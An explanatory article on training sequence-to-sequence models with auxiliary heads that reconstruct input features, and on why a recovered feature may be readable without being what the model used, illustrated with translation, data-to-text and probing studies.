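# Training a model to predict its own input features as an explanation of its outputs, and testing whether the explanation is faithful

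## The idea of explaining an output by recovering the input

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one sequence as input and generates another, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The standard use is machine translation, such as from English to German. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it produced one word rather than another.

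One way to explain a network's output is to also train the network to recover named features of its input, such as a particular word, a field in a data record, or a tag, from the intermediate values it computes. The recovered features then serve as the explanation. For example, if a translation model produces a polite pronoun and "polite" is among the recovered features, the explanation would be that the model produced the pronoun because it had retained "polite" from the input.

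### From input to output

The usual design has an encoder, which turns the input into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which produces the output from them. Each vector the network computes at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

Early encoder-decoder translation models compressed the whole input sentence into one fixed-length vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) showed that such a model translated long sentences poorly. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital", but the model's French translation ended with words that mean "depending on his state of health".

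Their remedy was attention. The encoder keeps a separate vector hⱼ for each input word. Before the decoder writes output word i, a small scoring network compares each hⱼ with the decoder's latest hidden state, sᵢ₋₁. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one, and the decoder receives the weighted sum of the m input vectors:

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₘhₘ

The weights are new at every step, so the decoder can draw mostly on one part of the sentence for one word and on another part for the next. The probability of the next word is then

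p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x) = g(yᵢ₋₁, sᵢ, cᵢ)

where x is the input, g is a learned function, and sᵢ is the decoder's new hidden state, which depends on the previous state, the previous word and cᵢ. Each word therefore has two sources. One is the input. The other is the target prefix, meaning the part of the output that already stands on the page, y₁ to yᵢ₋₁.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, whose encoder and decoder are built around attention instead of the step-by-step recurrence of older networks. The paper's decoder has six layers. In each, every output position can draw on the entire source, but a mask restricts it to earlier output tokens. A Transformer decoder therefore has one vector per layer and position rather than a single "decoder state", so anyone who claims to have read a feature from it has to specify which vector.

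Most large language models today are decoder-only. They have no separate encoder, and one stack of layers processes the input and output as a single running text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the encoder-decoder design as still useful for structured transformations where input and output are clearly distinct. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining, but after instruction tuning the encoder-decoder models matched them and ran more efficiently.

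### A translator with a formality tag

English uses "you" for both the familiar German "du" and the polite "Sie", and the English sentence often doesn't show which is right. For example, "Are you kidding?" can become "Machst du Witze?" or "Machen Sie Witze?". In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) addressed this by ending the English sentence with a formality tag, a special token meaning "informal" or "polite".

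They trained an encoder-decoder with attention on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. Automatic rules based on German pronouns and imperative verbs labelled 0.48 million of the pairs polite and 1.09 million informal, and the rest counted as neutral. In each pass through the data, each labelled pair had a 50% chance of carrying its tag, and each neutral pair had a 50% chance of carrying a random one. The model therefore had to learn to handle missing tags and tags unrelated to the sentence.

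The English wording and the German words already produced can also affect whether the translator chooses a polite or informal form. "You foolish boy" suggests informal speech, and "du" would be ungrammatical after "Machen". On 2,000 test sentences that contained a form of "you" but had no tag, the translator's German was polite in 351 cases and informal in 1,471.

### A second output that predicts the input

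Now add an auxiliary head to this translator. (Sennrich and colleagues' own system had none; the head is an addition for the sake of the example.) An auxiliary head is a small extra output that predicts input features from a hidden state and learns together with the rest of the model. Here it takes the decoder state from which the translator produces the pronoun, and returns one probability for "polite" and one for "informal". Training minimises a sum:

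total loss = output loss + λ × feature loss

The output loss is high when the model gives the correct German words a low probability. The feature loss is high when the head gives the true tag a low probability, and the number λ sets how much this loss counts relative to the output loss. Training adjusts the shared layers to reduce both losses, so teaching the head to predict the tag also changes the translator.

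Earlier models with extra outputs of this kind were mostly built for purposes other than explanation. In *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016) trained a translation model to rebuild the whole source sentence from its decoder states, because translation models of the time tended to skip some words and translate others twice. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) describes a simulated agent with an extra head that predicts verbal explanations of its situation. The environment supplied these explanations during training, and the head was meant to improve the agent's internal representations.

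A probe resembles an auxiliary head but is trained separately from the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes training a model on its task, freezing it, and then fitting a separate classifier to predict some property from the model's hidden states. A successful probe is evidence about a model that was not trained to help the probe succeed. The evidence from an auxiliary head is harder to interpret, since training may have put the feature into the hidden state just so that the head could find it. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that reconstructing the source from decoder states was too easy, and the loss soon fell to almost zero. The paper instead reconstructs the source from the translation, to keep the model from simply reserving part of its decoder states to store the input sentence.

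### Why predict something already known

The head reads the model's internal state, so its prediction is meant to show whether information visible in the input was still available when the model chose the word. In the doctor example, "health care worker" was in the input but was apparently lost in the fixed-length vector, at least in any form the decoder could turn into French.

The head is most informative when the translator makes a mistake. Suppose the translator receives the polite tag but writes "du". If the head returns "informal", the tag was probably lost or garbled on the way to the decoder state, and a developer would look for the fault there. If the head returns "polite", the tag reached the decoder state and something else probably determined the pronoun, so the developer would look elsewhere.

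*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) measures how much of a 512-token text can be recovered from a single hidden state. Badger froze a trained model, took its last hidden state at the final token, and trained a new decoder to regenerate the text from that vector. With a Transformer trained to predict the next token, the decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right, hardly better than the 4.7% it got with an untrained network. With models trained to regenerate their input, it got 33.5% for a Transformer and 77% for another architecture, the masked mixer. Next-token training thus seems to give a model little reason to keep its input in recoverable form. The result supports the case for adding an auxiliary head trained to recover the input, but it also confirms that the head alters what it is supposed to measure.

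*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. It proved that in decoder-only Transformers, two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token, and that training does not undo this. Billions of comparisons in six language models found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues also rebuilt exact prompts, but they needed the hidden states at every position of a layer and the model itself, so that they could try candidate tokens until one matched. Badger's decoder had a single vector and a budget of about 24 hours on an H100 chip.

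The two findings are compatible, but together they require a careful definition of "contains". Saying that a state contains the tag is informative only if it means that a small head or probe can readily recover the tag. If any procedure counted, however laborious, almost every state would contain almost everything, and we would learn nothing new from the head's success.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

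Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. A recovered feature is therefore faithful if it matches what the model used.

An explanation can have faithfulness or plausibility without the other. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince no one, because no one could follow it. Asking people which features they would use, then presenting their answers as the explanation, would produce something perfectly plausible but unrelated to the model. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the dangerous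 ones. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the actual basis of the prediction.

They argue that human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the system reached its answers.

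Readers can make the same mistake with an auxiliary head, and its accuracy score makes the mistake more tempting. The head is trained on the true tag, so a score of 99% would mean its prediction matches the input tag 99% of the time. "Polite" next to "Sie" also looks right to a reader. Such an explanation is accurate about the input and plausible to the user, but it could still be unfaithful.

The head being part of the model does not show that its explanation is faithful. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, list auxiliary tasks among the methods that build interpretability into the model, and probes among those applied afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold both to the same standard, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to be verified. Their cautionary example is attention, whose weights αᵢⱼ seemed to explain a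 model's outputs until several studies cast doubt on this.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation short enough for a person to follow leaves out part of the computation, so for some inputs it won't match what the model does. Such an input can always be found, so every method fails under a yes-or-no standard, including the useful ones. They proposed asking instead which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough for. This seems right for recovered features, since the tag might well matter for "Are you kidding?" and not for "You foolish boy". But a graded standard needs a scale, which they left as an open problem. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues still found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, only a range of tests whose results often disagree.

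### Three claims about one recovered tag

Suppose the translator receives "Are you kidding?" with the polite tag and writes "Machen Sie Witze?", and the head correctly predicts "polite" from the state that produced "Sie". A person could take this as support for three different claims.

The most modest claim is that the state contains the tag, in the narrow sense that a small prediction head can recover it. If the head also succeeds on sentences outside its training data, that is fairly direct evidence for the claim, though the head might still be relying on the "Machen" in the target prefix.

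A stronger claim is that the output depends on the tag, so that changing the tag, or its trace in the hidden state, would change the pronoun. The head's prediction cannot establish this, so the example so far leaves open whether the tag had any part in the "Sie". Belinkov makes the same point about probes, which reveal a correlation between hidden states and a property but don't show whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Lyu and colleagues distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses; a translation model may encode a sentence's syntax tree without using it. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input or the hidden state, made to see what else changes.

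The remaining claim is that the tag is the reason a person should cite. Showing that the output depends on the tag is not enough to establish this, because an output depends on many things. If "you" were replaced with "they", the German would probably contain neither "du" nor "Sie", yet someone who asks why the translator wrote "Sie" and not "du" does not want to hear about the word "you". Following Tim Miller, who drew on work in the social sciences, Madsen and colleagues observe that good explanations select one or two causes from a possibly endless number. Which causes to select depends on who is asking. A subtitle editor may be content with "the polite setting was on", while a developer may need to know whether the tag or the target prefix determined the choice of "Sie".

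With an auxiliary head, whoever designs it makes much of that selection before training, by choosing which features the head will predict. If the wording of "You foolish boy" pushes the translator towards "du", a head that can only output "polite" or "informal" cannot indicate that the wording was the cause.

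## How sequence-to-sequence models are trained to recover their inputs

Since about 2016, researchers have trained sequence-to-sequence models to recover their inputs, mainly to make translations and summaries more complete and accurate. Their systems share one training objective but differ in which hidden states the extra head takes as input, what it predicts, and how heavily its errors are weighted.

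### The joint loss and its gradient

Write h for a hidden state that both the output layer and the head read, and L_out and L_feat for the output loss and the feature loss. The total loss is then

L = L_out(h) + λ L_feat(h)

Training works by gradient descent: it calculates how L would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers L. The parameters θ of the layers that compute h affect both losses only through h, so the chain rule gives

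∂L/∂θ = (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ (∂L_out/∂h + λ ∂L_feat/∂h)

The shared layers therefore receive the sum of two corrections, one from the output and one from the head.

In the politeness example, suppose the head computes the probability of "polite" as p = σ(w·h), where w is a vector of learned weights and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the true tag is "polite", the feature loss is −log p, and its gradient is

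∂L_feat/∂h = −(1 − p)w

A training step then pushes h in the direction of w, by an amount proportional to λ(1 − p). The push is fifty times as strong when p is 0.5 as when p is 0.99. For informal inputs the push goes the opposite way, so the states for polite and informal sentences move apart along w and the tag becomes easy to read from them. Training also updates w, so the head and the states adapt to each other. If a developer blocks the gradient from the head to h, the head's loss updates only w, and the head is in effect a probe trained alongside the model.

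The feature loss doesn't require w to affect the output. Suppose the output layer scores the word "Sie" as u·h. If u is perpendicular to w, moving h along w doesn't change that score, and the model can lower the feature loss by storing the tag in a direction that doesn't affect the output layer's scores. Only the output loss rewards a connection between w and the output, and only to the extent that the tag helps predict the German.

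When the head has to rebuild a whole source sentence of m words, the feature loss is a sum over those words:

L_feat = −[log R(x₁ | s) + log R(x₂ | x₁, s) + … + log R(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁, s)]

Here s stands for all the decoder states and R for the probability that the head assigns to the correct word. The head receives the correct earlier source words as it predicts each new one, so some of its success can come from patterns in the source language. For instance, "worker" is a likely next word after "health care" even without the translator's states.

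### Encoder states or decoder states

The error signal from a head on the encoder changes only the encoder. Such a head can show that the encoder's states retain a feature, but the decoder might still ignore it. The error signal from a head on the decoder passes back through the decoder and its attention into the encoder, so it can change both. A decoder state is the more natural basis for explaining one output word because it is closer to the point where the model chooses that word, although it also contains information about the preceding target words.

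*Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2018) compared the two positions on 2.15 million pairs of Chinese and English subtitles. Chinese speakers often leave out pronouns that English requires. One Chinese line meaning "Did you bake it?" had no word for "it", and an ordinary translation model translated the line as "Are you baked?". Wang and colleagues used the English side of the training data to mark the missing pronouns in the Chinese, then trained heads to rebuild the Chinese sentence with the pronouns filled in.

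Wang and colleagues measured quality in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference. A baseline trained on the filled-in Chinese scored 32.67. Using the heads only in training raised the score to 33.67 with a head on the encoder, 33.15 with one on the decoder, and 34.02 with both. The encoder head helped mostly with sentences of fewer than five words, and the decoder head with sentences of more than fifteen. They suggest that a complete encoder state is enough for a short sentence, but that in a long one information can still get lost between the encoder and the decoder.

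The gain probably did not come from size alone. The two heads added 73.8 million parameters to a model of 86.7 million, but enlarging the baseline's hidden layer by a similar number of parameters brought its score to only 32.00.

### What the head predicts, and with what weight

Heads can predict the input's own words, the fields of a data record, or derived features, which the input does not state but which can be inferred from it. The pronouns missing from the Chinese sentences are derived features, and including them helped. When Wang and colleagues trained both heads to rebuild the original Chinese sentence, without the pronouns, the translation score was 33.25. It was 35.08 when they filled in the pronouns and also used the heads to help choose the final translation.

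A follow-up, *Learning to Jointly Translate and Predict Dropped Pronouns* (Wang, Way and colleagues, 2018), added a separate loss for predicting the pronouns. Another program marked where a pronoun was missing, and the model had to predict which one. A single prediction head took both encoder and decoder states as input, and the best version of the model reached 36.53 BLEU.

Derived features complicate the explanation because the head recovers something that does not appear explicitly in the input. During training, the decoder also receives the correct English sentence, one word at a time, including the pronoun "it". A head that reads decoder states could therefore learn to detect the pronoun in the English rather than infer it from the Chinese.

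Models can also be trained to recover structured inputs. Song, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Information Preserving for Graph-to-Text Generation*, worked with graphs that represent the meaning of a sentence as concepts joined by labelled relations. They worried that a model given a graph for "the boy wants" might write "the girl wants" if that phrase was more common in the training data. They used two heads. One takes the decoder states for pairs of output words, such as "wants" and "boy", and predicts the relation between them. The other rebuilds the whole graph, written out as a sequence. Together the heads improved BLEU by more than 2 points. Bai, Song and Zhang (2020), in *Online Back-Parsing for AMR-to-Text Generation*, similarly had the decoder predict the graph while it generated the sentence. Predicting relations between particular words is attractive for explanation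 because it ties each recovered feature to specific words in the output.

Song and colleagues gave each head its own weight λ and chose both weights by testing on development data. Niu, Xu and Carpuat (2018), in *Bi-Directional Differentiable Input Reconstruction for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, found that weighting each of two reconstruction losses at 0.5 worked better than giving them the same weight as the translation loss, by about 0.2 BLEU on Turkish and English. Both papers judged the weights by output quality, so the weights they chose may not give the most faithful explanation. Weights from different papers are also hard to compare, since some losses are sums over many words and others are averages.

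### Rebuilding the source sentence

The translation system of Tu and colleagues was the model for much of this work. They started from an encoder-decoder with attention, trained on 1.25 million Chinese-English sentence pairs, and added a second decoder, the reconstructor, that writes the Chinese sentence again from the first decoder's states. To rebuild source word j, the reconstructor takes a weighted sum of all those states:

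ĉⱼ = α̂ⱼ₁s₁ + α̂ⱼ₂s₂ + … + α̂ⱼₙsₙ

This is attention in reverse, with weights the reconstructor learns separately. Tu and colleagues set λ to 1, started from the trained translator's parameters, and trained the whole system for another 10 epochs (passes through the data).

They also used the reconstructor after training. A translator usually finds its output by beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial translations at every step, where k is the beam size. Their system computed a reconstruction score for each finished candidate, combined it with the candidate's probability, and chose the candidate with the best total. This corrected a known flaw of translation models: the more candidates the search considered, the more it favoured translations that were far too short. On the validation set the BLEU scores were:

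| Beam size | Probability only | Probability and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.46 | 36.34 |
| 100 | 25.80 | 37.35 |
| 1000 | 1.38 | 37.77 |

With a beam of 1000 and no reconstruction, translations averaged 4.6 words, compared with 27 for the reference. A translation that short leaves out most of the source, so the reconstructor gives it a poor score.

On the test sets, the baseline scored 30.65 with a beam of 10. Using the reconstructor only in training raised this to 31.17, and also using it to rerank the candidates raised it to 31.73, or 32.94 with a beam of 100. The baseline had trained for 15 epochs before the extra 10 began, so a little of the training gain may reflect longer training. In a manual check of 200 sentences, the share of source words the model failed to translate fell from 18.2% to 16.2%, and the share it translated more than once fell from 3.9% to 2.4%.

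Reranking lets the recovered input influence the output, which an ordinary auxiliary head can't do once training is over. But it only influences the choice between finished sentences, so it doesn't show which source word led the model to write a particular English word. The reconstructor also reads every decoder state, including those after the English word is written. If it recovers the Chinese word for "airport", it may have recovered it from a state that already reflects the English word "airport".

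Later tests of the training method were less encouraging. Niu and colleagues tried reconstruction from hidden states on eight translation directions with little training data (about 60,000 to 207,000 sentence pairs). Like Wang and colleagues, they put heads on both the encoder and the decoder, and they left out reranking. BLEU changed by −0.19 to +0.21. Reconstruction error on the training data became extremely low, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the hidden states had memorised the input without becoming more useful for translation.

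They instead made the model translate its own translation back into the source language, so that the information had to pass through actual words. This version gained between 0.22 and 0.66 BLEU in all eight directions. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* applied the same remedy to a model trained on medical texts, which had translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as a statement about patients with kidney disease. On texts from other fields, the share of fluent translations unrelated to their source fell from 35% to 29%. This is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation, because the variant that most improves the output recovers the input from the finished text and therefore no longer gives information about the hidden states.

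### Predicting data records from blocks of text

Unlike a translation, which should convey everything in the source, a summary of a table should convey only a small part of it. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a set of 4,853 written summaries of professional basketball games, paired with the games' statistics. A summary has about 337 words, and its table has about 628 records, each made up of an entity, a type and a value, such as "Russell Westbrook, points, 50".

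Wiseman and colleagues' models wrote fluent summaries with many false statements, such as "the Rockets were able to out-rebound the Rockets". To encourage accuracy, the team adapted the reconstruction method to tables. They cut the sequence of decoder states into blocks of up to 100 and trained a small network to predict three records from each block.

Nobody had labelled which records belonged to which block, so the loss lets the head choose. For a block b and a table t it is

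L_feat(b) = min over r in t of [−log p₁(r | b)] + the same for p₂ and p₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the head's three predictions. Each term compares a prediction with whichever record in the table already fits it best, and training makes that record more probable still. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its entity, type and value.

This is a loose target for an explanation, because the head can lower its loss by predicting any record in the table, whether or not the text in that block mentions it. Wiseman and colleagues also tried penalizing differences between the three predictions, which pushes the head towards predicting the same record three times.

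To test accuracy, a separate program extracted factual claims from the finished summaries and looked them up in the table. For summaries by human writers, the table supported 92% of the extracted claims. The baseline, which could either generate a word or copy a value from the table, reached 47.6% on the development set. Reconstruction raised this to 57.8%, and adding the extra penalty raised it to 60.7%. With a beam of 5 instead of 1, reconstruction alone did better, reaching 62.1% compared with 57.5% when the penalty was added. Human raters found 2.31 contradicted facts per sentence in the baseline's text, 1.83 with reconstruction and 1.16 with both reconstruction and the penalty.

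Reconstruction helped that baseline, but a better copying method helped more. A model with no reconstruction head, which first decided whether to copy and then which record to copy from, reached 68.9%, or 71.1% with a beam size of 5. Wiseman and colleagues point out that training this model amounts to reconstruction at the level of single words, because the decoder learns to pick the record behind each copied value. The chosen record also supplies the copied word, so the choice directly affects the output, as the predicted features do in a bottleneck design.

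### Rebuilding whole records in order

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) made the target much more specific in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning*. Their system for RotoWire first selects and orders the records to mention. At each word, it reweighs the selected records based on the text so far, and the decoder either generates a word or copies a value.

During training, a recurrent network reads the decoder's states and writes out the records behind the human summary, in the order in which the summary mentions them. For each record it must produce all four fields: type, entity, value, and whether the player or team was at home. For k records the main part of the loss is the average over all 4k fields:

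L_feat = −(1/4k) × the sum of log p(field) over all fields

The reconstruction loss had the same weight as the loss for the text. Chen and colleagues compared the system with and without reconstruction on 728 test games:

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts that the table supports, per summary | 34.65 | 32.43 |
| Share of stated facts that the table supports | 89.3% | 89.3% |
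| Share of stated facts that the human summary also contains | 35.5% | 36.9% |
| Share of the human summary's facts that the system states | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| Similarity to the human order of facts | 19.5% | 20.3% |
| BLEU | 16.70 | 16.38 |

The head made the system a little more selective and brought its order closer to the human one, but its summaries contained fewer facts. Chen and colleagues say that reconstruction makes the text more faithful to the data. The automatic test doesn't support this, since the share of supported facts was the same with and without reconstruction, though it had risen from 89.2% to 89.9% on the validation games. But when three raters compared summaries of 50 games, the score for avoiding errors rose from 0.03 to 0.37 on a scale from −1 to +1.

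An ordered list of records looks much more like an explanation than three arbitrary records per block. A reader could compare it with the summary to see where each sentence seems to come from. However, the head learned to list the records that a human writer had used. It was also active only in training, so the finished system produced no such list.

### Whether anyone tested the explanation

Several of these papers evaluated the recovered content. Tu and colleagues asked two people to rate 200 translations. The reconstruction score correlated at about 0.5 with their ratings of adequacy (how much of the source's meaning the translation conveys) and about 0.3 with their ratings of fluency. This is good evidence that the score can help pick a complete translation, which was its intended use.

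In their follow-up on Chinese subtitles, Wang and colleagues measured how accurately the model predicted the missing pronouns. The jointly trained head scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while an earlier, separate program scored 0.66.

Neither result shows that the model relied on what the head recovered, and the papers didn't need to show this because they never presented the recovered content as an explanation. For a basketball summary, a first test would be to change a player's points in the table from 23 to 32 and check whether the recovered record and the written sentence both change. Tu, Wiseman, Chen and their colleagues instead compared systems trained with and without the head, which shows how the extra loss affects a model during training, but not why a trained model wrote a particular sentence.

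### Auxiliary reconstruction in algorithmic reasoning

*Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective to networks that learn to imitate classical algorithms step by step. Depth-first search, for example, explores a graph by following each path as far as it goes. Its state at each step records every node's colour and when the search discovered and finished with that node. An encoder turns the current state into vectors, a processor simulates one step of the algorithm, and a decoder predicts the next state.

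Huang and colleagues added heads that rebuild the current state from the encoder's vectors. The total loss is a sum over the steps of the algorithm:

L = Σₜ (prediction lossₜ + λ × reconstruction lossₜ)

They tested the method on CLRS, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms in which the training problems have around 10 elements and the test problems have up to 64. With λ at 0.1, average accuracy rose from 83.63% to 87.11%. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 93.8% on graph algorithms but fell from 61.1% to 58.9% on search algorithms.

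Besides adding the reconstruction loss, Huang and colleagues replaced the usual simple encoder with a more powerful one that lets neighbouring nodes exchange information. The new encoder probably accounts for much of the improvement on graphs. When they kept the simple encoder and added only the reconstruction loss, the gains were marginal and limited to some of the tasks. With the new encoder, results on graph algorithms stayed stable as they varied λ from 0, which removes the reconstruction loss, to 0.2.

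A second version hides part of the state from the encoder and trains the heads to predict only the hidden values, with λ at 1. It reached 88.41%, although this figure is from the best of five settings for how much to hide. If a node's colour is hidden from the encoder, a head that recovers it must rely on the rest of the state, for instance on the rule that a node with a finishing time is black. Correct predictions are therefore evidence that the encoder has learned how the parts of a state depend on each other. Unlike in the first version, they don't show that the encoder kept a particular value from its input.

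The method was partly motivated by the need to diagnose mistakes. When a network of this kind makes a mistake, the prediction loss alone is not enough to determine whether the encoder lost the necessary information or the processor misused it. A reconstruction head could help to distinguish these causes, as in the politeness example. Huang and colleagues used theirs only to train the encoder and measured accuracy on the algorithms, so they did not test whether reconstruction errors show which part is at fault.

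## A feature can be readable without being used

Offering a recovered feature as an explanation relies on a short argument. For the translator with the formality tag, it goes like this:

1. The head recovers the tag from the decoder state.
2. So the decoder state contains the tag.
3. The translator computes the pronoun from the decoder state.
4. So the translator computed the pronoun from the tag.

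Statement 2 follows from 1 if "contains" means only that a small head can recover the tag. Statement 3 is true because of how the network is built. But 4 doesn't follow from 2 and 3. A shop receipt, for example, lists the prices and the date. You can work out the total from the receipt and also read the date from it, but the total doesn't depend on the date.

Let h be the decoder state, r(h) the head's answer and g(h) the pronoun. The pronoun depends on the tag only if g changes when the part of h that carries the tag changes. The head's success is a fact about r, so it doesn't show whether g changes in this way.

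An extra premise could make the argument valid, such as that a network keeps only the information it uses. Experiments since 2020 have found many networks for which this premise is false, though it is somewhat plausible because a network has limited capacity and training rewards only what lowers the loss.

### A translator that stores the tag and ignores it

The argument can fail even when the evidence looks excellent. In an invented example, a translator's decoder responds to the word "Sir". The cue is realistic, since *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) excluded sentences with words such as "sir", "officer" and "Mr." from a politeness test because these words leave only one appropriate level of politeness.

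Suppose a company trains the translator on customer messages and takes each formality tag from the customer's account settings. In the training data, the German has "Sie" whenever the English contains "Sir" and "du" whenever it doesn't. The presence or absence of "Sir" matches the tag in 95% of sentences.

The decoder state has two components, h = (a, b). The first is 1 for a polite tag and −1 for an informal one. The second is 1 if the sentence contains "Sir" and −1 if it doesn't. The head and the output layer compute

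p("polite") = σ(6a)  and  p("Sie") = σ(6b)

Since σ(6) is 0.998 and σ(−6) is 0.002, both are almost certain of their answers. For 1,000 sentences, half of them tagged polite, the results are:

| Tag | Contains "Sir" | Sentences | Head's answer | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polite | yes | 475 | polite | Sie |
| polite | no | 25 | polite | du |
| informal | yes | 25 | informal | Sie |
| informal | no | 475 | informal | du |

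The head is right in all 1,000 cases, and the pronoun agrees with the tag in 950 of them. Anyone who saw both results would probably conclude that the tag determines the pronoun.

Swapping the tag in every sentence without changing the English reverses the sign of a but doesn't affect b, so the head's answer flips 1,000 times and the pronoun never changes. Adding or removing "Sir" changes the pronoun every time but never changes the head's answer.

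More training wouldn't fix this, because once the translator has b, the tag adds no information about the German pronoun.

The 50 mismatches are the only clue in the ordinary data that the model uses "Sir" rather than the tag, since the pronoun follows "Sir" in all of them. If "Sir" and the tag had always agreed, the company might have found out only when a customer with a polite setting wrote a message without "Sir" and the translation came back with "du".

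It can also be unclear how a real formality tag influences the output. Sennrich and colleagues supposed that their translation model learns to attend to the tag, but *Controlling Neural Machine Translation Formality with Synthetic Supervision* (2019) pointed out that nobody had verified this empirically.

### Why a trained head is weaker evidence than a probe

One reason a probe might find a feature is that the task needed it. An auxiliary head's success at predicting the feature is little evidence of this, because the feature loss rewards the model for storing the feature whether or not the task needs it.

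Suppose, using invented numbers, that a probe succeeds on 95% of the features a model uses and 60% of those it doesn't. If a feature is initially as likely to be used as not, the probe's success raises the probability of use to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. Now suppose a trained head succeeds on 99% of used features and 98% of unused ones. The head reads features more accurately than the probe, but its success leaves the probability at about 50%, so it is almost no evidence of use.

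Even the 60% for probes is plausible. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One set of networks was trained only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then fitted probes to tell past from present in other sentences, where guessing would score 50%. The probes scored 78% to 83% on these networks, and 80% to 83% on networks trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses.

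Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, which had been fitted to a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. This is the closest parallel to an auxiliary head, because the feature entered the network through one training objective and remained after training on the main task.

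They also found that a network can store noise. In an artificial task, the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared in half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in networks with smaller hidden states.

Researchers often add an auxiliary head with the stated aim of making the model store the feature. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) trains each agent in a team to predict its teammates' movements and rewards from its own hidden state, partly so that the state will retain information about them. Finding that information afterwards mainly confirms that the training worked. It doesn't show that the agents use the information, and in RECAP, a system that trains hidden states to stay readable, the readable content barely affects behaviour.

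### Early criticism of probes

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a feature by removing the feature and measuring how much the model's predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the final hidden states of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They then removed the direction the probe used from those states, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

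BERT originally predicted 94% of the words correctly. The results were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after erasing the property | Words correct after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
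| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries fairly well, yet erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing the property, though six is a very small sample. Erasing one of the six, grammatical relations, meant removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so the method can't clearly show whether the model used that property.

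The phrase-boundary result applies only to the last step of the computation. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them by then. This experiment also left the word BERT had to predict visible in the input. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than the random control did.

Similar doubts apply to translation models. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) looked at verbal aspect, which is whether a verb presents an action as completed or ongoing. A simple classifier could predict aspect from the encoder's vectors with 90.95% accuracy. But the translation models chose the right tense only about as often as older phrase-based systems, which have no representation of the whole sentence. The decoder apparently lost some of the information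 the encoder had stored.

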